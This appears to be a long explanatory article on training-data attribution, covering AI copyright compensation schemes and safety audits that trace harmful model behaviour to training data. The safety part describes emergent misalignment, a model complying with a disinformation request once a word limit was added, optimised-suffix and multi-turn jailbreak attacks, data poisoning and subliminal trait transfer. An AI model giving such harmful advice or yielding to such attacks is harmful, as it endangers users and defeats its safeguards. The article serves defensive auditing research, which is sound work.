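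Ruth lost customers because the chatbot exists, and she would have lost the same ones if the developer had left her guide out of the training data. US courts disagree about whether copyright law should count that kind of loss. The law professor Christopher Yoo describes the dispute in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). A 2025 report from the US Copyright Office and non-binding remarks in *Kadrey v. Meta* supported the theory of market dilution, which holds that AI outputs can harm authors by competing with their books, even if no output resembles any particular book. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rejected the theory. Yoo argues that evidence that training caused a loss of demand is not enough to decide the question.

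The next important ruling may come from the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in November that the judge would soon consider whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), one of the 56 outside briefs in the case, argues that rights held by individuals are a poor fit for a harm that authors suffer collectively.

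### Paying for lost profits

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would pay Ruth and not Omar. In "Permission to Learn", an essay published in the *Network Law Review* in October 2026, Gans proposes letting AI companies train on any work without asking. Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, a critical commentary on the essay, describes the compensation that would follow. Once the model is on the market, a creator whose losses exceed a threshold could claim

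payment = profit if the AI had never existed − actual profit

Creators could not refuse to let companies train on their work. For training copies, they would also lose access to statutory damages, which a court can award for each work without proof of loss.

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) models the scheme mathematically. Suppose 1,000 readers each have a maximum price they would pay for a book, and these maximums are spread evenly from $0 to $40. The author earns the most by charging $20, when 500 people buy the book and the author earns $10,000. Now suppose every reader has a chatbot with a 25% chance of supplying the book's content. Owning the book is then worth 25% less to each reader, so the maximums run from $0 to $30. The best price falls to $15, 500 people still buy, and the author earns $7,500.

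The loss is $2,500, or 25% of the original income. If the threshold is 20%, the AI company owes the full $2,500, and if it is 30%, the company owes nothing. The author's contribution to the chatbot doesn't enter the calculation. In the model, the quality of AI training depends on the total amount of content, and no single work affects it.

Gans finds that this scheme gives creators more reason to invest in good work than they would have without copyright protection, while letting developers train on everything. Lowering the threshold increases the benefit to society, as long as the AI company can afford the payments.

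However, the mathematical model leaves out cases like Ruth's. It assumes that authors lose sales only when a developer has trained on their own work, so their loss is the same whether the comparison is with a world without AI or a world with an AI that never saw the work. Ruth's loss is $8,000 under the first comparison and nothing under the second. A legislature that adopted the scheme would have to choose between them. The first would make AI companies pay for ordinary competition as well as for copying, and the second would again require knowing what the chatbot would have been like without Ruth's guide.

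### Who pays to prove the loss?

Nobody can rerun a year of book sales without AI the way a developer can retrain a model. If a wet summer also kept hikers at home, Ruth would need an expert to work out how much of the $8,000 was due to the chatbot. Brinsa mainly objects that creators would have to pay for this work themselves when their income has already fallen.

The 2024 model avoids the problem by assuming that everyone learns the size of each creator's harm after the AI launches. It leaves out the cost of calculating damages, which Gans notes would matter in practice. That cost could undo much of the scheme's benefit. An author who has lost $2,500 won't hire a $10,000 expert to recover it, and lowering the threshold won't change that. Brinsa points out that unpaid claims weaken the incentives on both sides. Creators can't count on compensation, and AI companies have less reason to stop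 their models from reproducing the works they trained on.

The essay concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed", and that a threshold saves administrative costs by leaving some losses unpaid. *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, an earlier article by Gans, gives a partial reply. It accepts that nobody can measure lost profits perfectly, and judges the scheme by whether it could identify and compensate the worst cases. That may work for a newspaper company with lawyers and detailed sales records, but it doesn't help an author whose loss, though serious to them, is small compared with the cost of a claim.

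Brinsa also worries about timing. The compensation scheme would require legislation, but Gans has already submitted a brief in the OpenAI litigation, and OpenAI has quoted it in support of fair use. If the court accepted that training is fair use and Congress never passed the law, creators would lose their claim over training and receive nothing in exchange, although they could still sue over outputs that copied their work.

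### The same sum for every book

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that a payment can be set without measuring either influence or loss. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal fees. The court gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, in an order cited by Brinsa.

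A book qualified if it was on a list of the pirated works and met conditions such as copyright registration. Its effect on Claude and its lost sales didn't matter. If Ruth's and Omar's books had both been on the list, each would have brought in the same amount, about $3,000, shared with any publisher that held rights. That is less than half of Ruth's loss for one year.

The settlement is a weak precedent for paying authors whenever a company trains on their books. The judge had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the remaining claims concerned the pirated copies. A developer that bought one copy of each book would not have faced those claims.

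Still, authors got paid without having to prove their losses. Brinsa credits statutory damages, which Gans would abolish for training copies. A flat payment is easy to calculate because it ignores differences between books, so it will overpay some authors and underpay others by any measure of contribution or harm.

### Paying into a common fund

Peukert (2025) argues in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, that the economic purpose of copyright is to encourage future creation, not to insure the income from existing works. The analysis cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers have used their work for AI training. It also cites studies in which activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell markedly after ChatGPT's release. If people stop writing such answers, developers will have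 less material for training future models.

Peukert compares four policies:

| Policy | Works available for training | Money for new works |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Nearly all | None |
| Free use unless the creator opts out | Fewer, as creators opt out | None |
| Voluntary licences | Those covered by a deal | Some, mainly where a deal is worth negotiating |
| Statutory licence | Nearly all | A royalty set by an independent authority |

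The statutory licence did best under most of the assumptions Peukert tried, and free use with an opt-out came last. The ranking depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as the cost of creating new works and the value of fresh data to AI companies. Peukert also expects AI companies to pass most of the cost of royalties on to users through higher prices.

Under this approach, if Omar had retired, he would get nothing for a grammar that transformed the chatbot, while someone documenting another rare language might get a grant. Influence could still help decide which kinds of new work to fund, but the useful measure would be the value of adding more data, as it was for the developer choosing what to train on next.

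Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a way to collect and distribute such money in the European Union. Open Future, a European think tank, published it in November as a discussion paper. It would work as follows:

- Any company that sells access to an AI model in the EU would pay if the model had trained on publicly available content, wherever the training took place. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but selling access to an open-source model would not.
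- The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund.
- The larger part of the fund would go to creators and other rightholders through collecting societies, which already distribute royalties for uses such as radio play. Authors and performers would have a guaranteed share, and they could not sign away their right to payment.
- A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

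A company with €1 billion of revenue would owe €20 million at an illustrative rate of 2%. It would owe this whether its model had learned mostly from Ruth, Omar or anyone else, so nobody would need to trace an output or prove a lost sale to calculate the payment.

Open Future chose a collective scheme because individual licences can't cover most of the content that developers use. Most existing deals are between the largest AI companies and the largest rightholders, which leaves out small creators and small developers. But each collecting society would still need a rule for dividing its share among its members. It could count works, use sales figures or try to estimate influence, though estimating influence would bring back all the problems of attribution.

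The proposal would also take away creators' current right under EU law to reserve publicly available works from commercial text and data mining. An illustrator who objected to AI training would have to put their pictures behind a paywall or another access control. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, among others, and Mistral had called for a European content levy earlier in the year. The proposal would give such companies legal certainty, so their support for it is weak evidence that creators would find it fair.

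### What different people want from attribution

Money is also only part of what creators want. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novelist who would allow training in return for payment, and an academic who would let a chatbot use papers for free but needs citations. A blanket licence, which covers a whole catalogue for one fee, might satisfy the novelist without any detailed attribution, but it wouldn't help the academic, whose reputation depends on readers knowing who wrote what.

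The conflicts are sharper when several groups use the same service, such as a chatbot that answers factual questions. Creators want it to share its revenue and quote them accurately, users want a simple answer for free, and the developer wants to keep both the users and the revenue. Some users want to know the sources so that they don't plagiarise by accident. Publishers may want a large licensing fee even if their authors would rather refuse. People can be on both sides, like the writers who want payment for their texts but illustrate them with generated art.

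Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single form of attribution can serve everyone and that the groups should negotiate one for each use. They distinguish three tests: whether an output resembles a work, whether the work influenced the model, and whether the developer used the work. The Bartz payments required only a version of the third test. The first may be enough for a reader checking a fact, since a matching source can support a claim even if the model learned it elsewhere.

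A few licences do tie payment to attribution. In September 2025 STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched a licence that requires AI music companies to use attribution software from the startup Sureel. Before relying on such a licence, a songwriter should ask whether the software measures resemblance or influence, because the two hardly agreed in the earlier experiment with pop music. They should also ask whether anyone has checked the software's scores against retrained models.

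Developers could instead build models whose outputs are easier to attribute. Wührl and colleagues describe a design in which separate parts of a model train on data from different owners, and a router chooses which parts to use for each output. The router's choices could then determine the payments. These choices would show whose part the model used, but not whether another owner's part could have done the same job, so owners of nearly identical data would still dispute who should be paid.

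Better measurements of influence would not give individual creators much more bargaining power. Wührl and colleagues count at least 26 licensing deals that publishers and platforms have made with AI companies without the creators' consent. An author with an accurate attribution score would still need a union, a collecting society or a law to turn it into a payment.

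## Which behaviour should a safety audit trace to data?

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a pan of burning oil to pour water on it. A safety auditor can ask which training data made that reply likely, or which data made the chatbot give dangerous advice as often as it does. Many attribution methods start from the loss on one output, so they address that reply. Someone deciding which data to remove usually cares more about how often such replies occur.

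### One harmful reply and a rate of harm

A model can give dangerous advice in many different words. In this invented example, an auditor samples many replies to the burning-oil question, then retrains the model without example P and again without example Q:

| Reply | All data | Without P | Without Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water on it | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| Carry the pan outside | 20% | 28% | 11% |
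| Turn off the heat and cover the pan | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Dangerous replies in total | 30% | 30% | 20% |

An auditor who attributed the loss on the water reply would remove P. Removing P makes that reply a fifth as likely, but the model gives dangerous advice just as often. Removing Q reduces the dangerous advice by a third, though it hardly affects the water reply.

The wording of a reply can also mislead an audit. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) explains that long harmful replies mix neutral phrases with unsafe content, which makes attribution of the whole reply noisy. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model recommended a black-market weapon to a user who wanted revenge. The reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They used an ordinary influence function to find influential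 training data, then grouped that data by topic. The top topics included legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

An auditor can instead measure a rate. For a model trained on the data S,

harm rate(S) = average of J(prompt, reply) over training runs, prompts and sampled replies

where J is 1 if a judge counts the reply as harmful and 0 otherwise. The group effect of a set G is then harm rate(D) − harm rate(D without G).

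Influence functions need a gradient, which an auditor can build from many replies. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sample ten replies to each prompt, have a judge score how well aligned each one is, and subtract the prompt's average score from each score to get a weight. If four replies score 9, 8, 2 and 1, the average is 5 and the weights are 4, 3, −3 and −4. The weighted sum of the replies' gradients contrasts aligned replies with misaligned ones. Anything all the replies share, such as being in English, cancels out.

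### Prompts, judges and training runs

The harm rate depends on which prompts the auditor chooses. Suppose removing document R lowers the rate by 10 points on medical questions only, and removing document T lowers it by 8 points on political questions only. If the audit uses equal numbers of each, removing R lowers the overall rate by 5 points and removing T lowers it by 4. If four fifths of the prompts are political, the reductions are 2 and 6.4 points, so T has the larger effect.

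Some behaviour appears only with particular prompts. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe a version of the open 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo 2 that refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When they added "no more than 50 words" to the request, it complied 95% of the time. Auditors who tested only the plain request would have found no harmful behaviour to trace to data.

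The choice of judge can also affect which data an audit identifies. Paulo and colleagues used another language model, Qwen 3 32B, to score replies from 0 to 9, and counted scores below 3 as misaligned. A higher threshold would also count replies that are merely careless, so data that teach carelessness could become more influential. Small changes to the threshold made no qualitative difference in their experiments. The scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, although two language models can make the same mistakes.

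Averaging over training runs and replies guards against chance results. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's planted habit of answering a nonsense word with a particular string of letters. In three runs with identical settings, the model gave that string on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. On one trained model, an attribution method picked out replies containing the string better than chance, but it did not when Nautiyal drew a fresh sample of replies from the same model.

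### Which bad advice does the most damage?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data. In the original case, which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient*, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Paulo and colleagues wanted to know whether all the harmful examples in such a dataset contribute equally. Their main experiment worked as follows:

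1. Fine-tune OLMo 3 7B, a newer relative of the model in Goodfire's study, on 5,900 examples of bad advice. There were three such datasets, about cars, careers and education.
2. Ask the model 44 questions, ten times each. They include what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make a quick buck, and whether to go scuba diving without training.
3. Use the contrast between aligned and misaligned replies to estimate every training example's influence with EK-FAC.
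4. Remove a fifth of the examples, retrain 12 times with different initial parameters and data orders, and ask the questions again.

The original model gave aligned replies more than 95% of the time. After training on bad career advice, about 45% of its replies were misaligned. The table shows how filtering changed the misaligned share. Its last two rows use WildGuard, an existing classifier of harmful requests and replies.

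| Career examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The repeated training matters for an effect this small. Each model gives 440 replies, so even if all replies were independent, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, and a 5-point drop would be weak evidence of an effect. With 12 models on each side, the standard error falls to about 1 point, although differences between training runs increase both errors.

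Removing the worst fifth probably helped so little because the examples were redundant. Training on a random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, so the remaining 80% were far more than enough to teach the behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues chose the 5% by influence, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. The low-influence examples therefore caused less misalignment, but they still caused some.

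The ranking was also informative between its extremes. The researchers divided the data into tenths by influence and trained separate models on each. The most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential produced about 20 points less. The misalignment rate fell overall down the ranking, though not at every step.

The most influential career advice was often absurd. One user asked about digital marketing courses, and the reply was to avoid all formal education and post randomly on social media. In one of the least influential examples, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asked for advanced training and got a beginners' course. A language model rated the examples for several properties, and its ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment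 less than selecting by influence did.

Part of the difference may come from how well the examples teach bad advice on the training subject itself. Models trained on only the least influential fifth gave bad advice on that subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full data. The influence scores don't separate learning the narrow task from generalising beyond it. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

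### Influence versus harmfulness

The career data put WildGuard at a disadvantage because it contained only bad advice, with no good advice to distinguish it from. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with half bad advice and half good. They compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171.

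Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the models slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's choices, even though EK-FAC's choices included more good advice. The difference is small, and Paulo and colleagues also describe the two methods as changing the misalignment rate equally well, so the result is best treated as a near tie. That is still surprising, because WildGuard was much better at recognising bad advice.

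Recognising bad examples is a different task from predicting their effects. Suppose a dataset has four good examples with no effect on the harm rate and four bad ones that raise it by 6, 4, 1 and 0 points. For simplicity, assume the effects add up. A developer can remove at most two examples.

| Method | Ranking, by effect on the harm rate | AUC | Fall in harm rate after removing the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
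| Classifier | bad 0, bad 1, bad 4, bad 6, then all the good | 1 | 1 point |
| Attribution | bad 6, bad 4, good, bad 1, good, bad 0, good, good | 0.81 | 10 points |

The classifier puts every bad example above every good one, so its AUC is perfect, but it ranks the bad examples in the worst possible order. If the developer could remove four examples, the classifier and attribution would both lower the harm rate by 11 points, but attribution would also discard a good example. An auditor with an accurate classifier and permission to remove everything it flags may gain nothing from attribution.

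Many attribution studies, like the toxicity test of Jiao and colleagues, check only whether a method finds known bad examples and do not retrain the model. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from individual harmful replies and check whether harmful examples they planted in the training data rank highest. On Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of the examples ranked in the top ten were planted.

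Attribution has a clearer advantage when training data weaken a model's safety without looking harmful. Reddy and colleagues studied Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning chatbots. They compared each example's gradient with gradients from 43,469 unsafe replies in another dataset, then removed the 20% of examples with the most similar gradients to create SafeTulu. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% that a language model judged least safe.

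To measure safety, they used an attack that adds a specially optimised string of characters to a harmful request. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training seeds:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Filtered by the judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

An attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation also succeeded least often with SafeTulu. In both tests, someone is trying to break the model's safeguards. An auditor who wants to know how often the model harms ordinary users would need different prompts, and might find that different data matter.

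### Do influence scores carry over to other models?

Recalculating influence for every model takes a lot of computation, so an auditor might hope to reuse one ranking of the training data across models. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo, Qwen and Llama models on the same bad advice, and all of them became more misaligned. For each model, removing the fifth of the data ranked most influential for that model always gave less misalignment than removing the fifth ranked least influential.

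But those examples differed between models. On the car advice, influence scores from different models usually had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Some difference would occur even with a single model, since scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama still helped, though less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Borrowing scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage, because the best borrowed scores sometimes came from a different family.

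Reddy and colleagues had more success with transfer. They computed all their scores with one 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the resulting filter also improved the Llama and Olmo models. They did not compare it with a filter based on each model's own scores, so their results don't show how much was lost by using Qwen's. Their task was also broader. Scores from different models may pick out the same parts of a varied collection as weakening safety, but rank 5,900 pieces of bad career advice differently by how much damage they do.

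### Measuring a trait inside the model

Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on a reply with a measure of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. They represent the trait by a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The strength of the trait is the product v · a, where a is the vector of activations. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1), the strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The influence function then becomes

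rise in trait strength without i ≈ (1/N) × g(trait) · H⁻¹ g(i)

where g(trait) is the gradient of the trait's strength. A negative result means that example i had strengthened the trait. In the revenge example, this measure led to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime instead of tax relief and cooking.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples, retrained Qwen 2.5 7B without the top-ranked ones, and had a language model score the retrained model's replies for evil. Their method did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential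 examples gave a score about ten times higher.

A much faster method skips gradients and measures how strongly the trait appears in the activations for each training example. It took 57 seconds on 1,000 examples, while the full method took 1,170 seconds plus a separate calculation of the curvature. The faster method doesn't estimate a counterfactual. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as extreme opinions do, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which contain nothing that looks evil.

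The shortcut was the best method on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations written by volunteers, raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

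A trait direction is a stand-in for behaviour, and it may not mean the same thing in two models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This made the copy significantly more misaligned, whereas removing the copy's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned. An auditor should therefore check that a direction tracks the harm rate in the model being audited before attributing the direction to data.

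### Filtering the data behind a released model

Most of these experiments used datasets that researchers had made harmful on purpose. Xiao and Aranguri instead studied a fault that arose in the ordinary training of OLMo 2, where the model complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. This behaviour appeared only after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected.

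They took 150 prompts that the model had refused before this stage and answered after it. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful reply, then averaged the differences into one direction. They also subtracted the activations for the two replies in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused it.

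They then changed the data, repeated the training stage and measured harmful replies to 120 separate prompts, with 100 replies to each:

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping had a larger effect than removal because the model then learned from refusals, as with the corrected labels discussed under debugging. Swapping also slightly lowered performance in mathematics. The comparison with source models is less even. Twenty language models wrote the replies, so if they appeared equally often, excluding every pair with a reply from any of four models would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the 30,000 pairs. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four,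 so the 84% doesn't show that those four were the only source of the fault.

With 30,000 pairs removed, the activation method did better than a gradient-based method and a language-model judge, at about a tenth of the cost. With the smallest removal tested, both of the others did better. An auditor who can remove only a few thousand pairs might therefore choose a different method.

### Testing a filter

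These experiments justify using attribution to choose data for a filtering test, but not to predict how safe the retrained model will be. Removing the most influential career advice still left about 40% of replies misaligned, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering language-model data.

An auditor should fix the prompts, the judge and the threshold before looking at the scores, and hold some prompts back for the final test. Encouragingly, Paulo and colleagues found that rankings built from one kind of question also predicted misalignment on the other kinds. The OLMo 2 fault shows why an auditor should vary the form of the requests as well as their subject.

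The filter, like a repair in debugging, needs to be tested over several training runs and compared with random removal and simple tools such as classifiers. Nautiyal found that ranking training steps by gradient size, without specifying any behaviour, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. A score that can't beat this ranking may mostly measure how much the model learned from the data rather than what it learned.

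The auditor also needs to test the retrained model for changes in other behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri found that their filtering made OLMo 2 slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. If the developer switches base models, the auditor has to repeat the retraining test, because data that did little harm to one model may do more harm to another.

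## Can a safety auditor clear a dataset by checking its examples one at a time?

An auditor who approves a dataset because no single example looks dangerous can be wrong, even if every check was correct. The auditor might check training examples separately, by reading each one or estimating its effect, to avoid the large amount of computation needed to retrain a model to test each filter. These checks can miss harm because several documents may each be enough to cause it, or because a trait can spread through thousands of examples that look harmless. In reinforcement learning, an early example can also change which data the model later learns from.

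### Groups that single removals miss

Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example are harmful documents, and the values are the percentage of replies that are dangerous. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, while removing C lowers the rate from 9% to 6%. An auditor who tests single removals would therefore delete C and keep A and B, and two thirds of the dangerous replies would remain. The bad career advice in the earlier experiments was even more redundant, since a random 5% of it was enough to cause the full misalignment.

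Studies have found that a small number of poisoned documents can change a model's behaviour even when the training set is very large, so a harmful group of examples may be tiny.

An auditor could instead add documents to a clean dataset, one at a time. Adding A alone would raise the rate by 6 points, so this test detects redundant documents. But it misses documents that cause harm only in combination. Suppose the harm requires two pieces of information, P and Q, and the dataset has two documents containing P and two containing Q. Removing any one document leaves both pieces in the data, and adding any one document supplies only one piece. Both tests miss the harm, although removing the two P documents would end it.

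Removing documents at random doesn't solve this either. If the auditor removes a random half of a large dataset, both copies of a duplicated document will be gone about one time in four, but all copies of a document that appears ten times will be gone only about one time in 1,000. The auditor needs some idea of which documents belong together, for example because they share a source, author or topic, and has to remove the whole group.

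### Traits carried by unrelated data

Grouping by topic works only if the harmful documents have a topic in common. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, called subliminal learning, in which the data had no visible connection to the trait they passed on. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
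2. Have it generate sequences of numbers.
3. Filter out anything that refers to owls.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model developed the teacher model's preference for owls, although an auditor who read the training data would see nothing about animals. Later experiments found similar effects with computer code and written reasoning.

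In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B students on 10,000 replies from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. If every training reply contributed equally, each would account for about 0.004 percentage points. They measured the preference from 5,000 answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points even if the answers are independent. That is about 170 times the effect of one training reply, so removing replies one at a time would reveal nothing. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples, which is another reason to test such data as a group.

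Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. Blank and colleagues trace this to the model's activations. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. Fine-tuning on those numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and the student acquires the preference too. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. A different model represents the same animal by a different direction. For instance, shifting an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers from a Qwen model with that trait.

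The effect also depends on the training method and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. These experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. The students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when they were tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when they were tested with an empty one. An auditor who tested only with the empty prompt could miss most of the effect.

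It is therefore unclear how much subliminal learning matters in large-scale training. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training methods the company doesn't publish.

### Can attribution find the carriers?

Attribution doesn't depend on what an example appears to be about, so it might find carriers that a reader would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this with three models and three animals for each. They ranked the number sequences, and also the individual tokens in them, by their estimated influence on answers naming the animal. They then trained separate students on each tenth of the ranking, with ten runs for each, and calculated

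separation = (preference from the top tenth − preference from the bottom tenth) / (preference from all the data − preference before fine-tuning)

For example, suppose training on all the data raises a preference from 10% to 50%, while training on the top tenth raises it to 40% and training on the bottom tenth raises it to 20%. The separation is (40 − 20) / (50 − 10) = 0.5. A useless ranking would score about 0.

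EK-FAC was the most reliable attribution method. Ranking tokens with it gave separations between 0.25 and 1.30 in all nine combinations of model and animal. Ranking whole sequences worked less well, and in three of the nine the separation was not significantly different from zero. This may be another case of dilution, with a few important tokens scattered across many sequences. Two simpler methods, which compare the directions of gradients, had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

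Results also varied between animals. For Qwen's preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens produced as strong an effect as the whole dataset. The same method worked much less well for Qwen's preference for elephants, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences. In some Llama and OLMo experiments, the lowest-ranked tokens produced about as much of the preference as the highest-ranked ones. An auditor who assumed that the lowest-ranked tokens were safe would have kept data that carried the preference.

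A method that does no attribution usually did better on tokens. It looks for positions where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers, and stops the student from learning those tokens. But it requires several alternative teachers, which an auditor of somebody else's data is unlikely to have.

The attribution methods also have to start from a known behaviour, in this case answers naming a particular animal. They can help an auditor who has noticed a strange preference, but they can't rule out traits that nobody has thought to test for. A more practical precaution is to record which model generated each part of a dataset, so that the auditor can retrain without all of one teacher's output.

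### When a model shapes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions or replies, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The updated model then produces or encounters the next round of training data. Removing an early experience therefore changes both the model and the data it later trains on.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* separates two ways of estimating the effect. Replay takes the recorded log, leaves out the learning from one experience and keeps all the later data fixed. Recollection leaves out the same learning but lets the altered model gather new data. For a small change in the weight of one experience, the paper proves that

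full effect = average replay effect + sum over possible later data of (change in their probability × final measurement they lead to)

In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, the second term is zero because the model has no effect on which data come next.

An example adapted from one of the paper's proofs has only two steps. A chatbot first complies with a harmful request and learns from the conversation. It now seems permissive, so there is a 50% chance that the next user asks for something harmful. If it had not learned from the first conversation, it would have seemed stricter and the chance would have been 12%. For simplicity, the second conversation alone determines how the finished model behaves:

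| Second request | Chance with learning from the first conversation | Chance without it | Does the finished model comply with harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50% | 12% | Yes |
| Harmless | 50% | 88% | No |

Replay keeps the second request fixed, so the replay effect of leaving out the first conversation is 0. The second term is (12% − 50%) × 1 + (88% − 50%) × 0 = −38 percentage points. The formula works for complete removal here because the final result depends only on the second request. An auditor who used replay would clear the first conversation, even though it raised the chance of a harmful model from 12% to 50%.

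More replays wouldn't help, because the auditor needs to know how users react to a changed model and can't learn that from a log of one model. Suppose the next user had a 50% chance of making a harmful request regardless of how the chatbot behaved. The log and every replay could look exactly the same, but the true effect of the first conversation would be zero.

A log is sometimes enough. If the model affects later data only through its actions, an auditor who knows how the model learns and chooses actions can calculate how likely the original and altered models were to take each one. The auditor can then give more weight to recorded sequences that the altered model would have been more likely than the original to produce. This works only if the original model had some chance of producing every sequence that the altered model could produce.

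The paper also proves that replay and the full effect can have opposite signs, so an auditor could remove an experience that was helping. The gap between the two becomes small when each training step is small and the model keeps trying all its options. Under those conditions, halving the learning rate cuts the paper's bound on the gap to about a quarter. These results concern small mathematical models, and the paper doesn't measure the gap for language models. An auditor could measure it directly by rerunning the reinforcement learning and letting the altered model generate new experiences.

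### Pretraining without a whole class of data

Retraining without a whole class of data can reveal effects that tests of single examples miss. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A looser filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier also flagged. To keep the amount of training equal, the models with filtered data were trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

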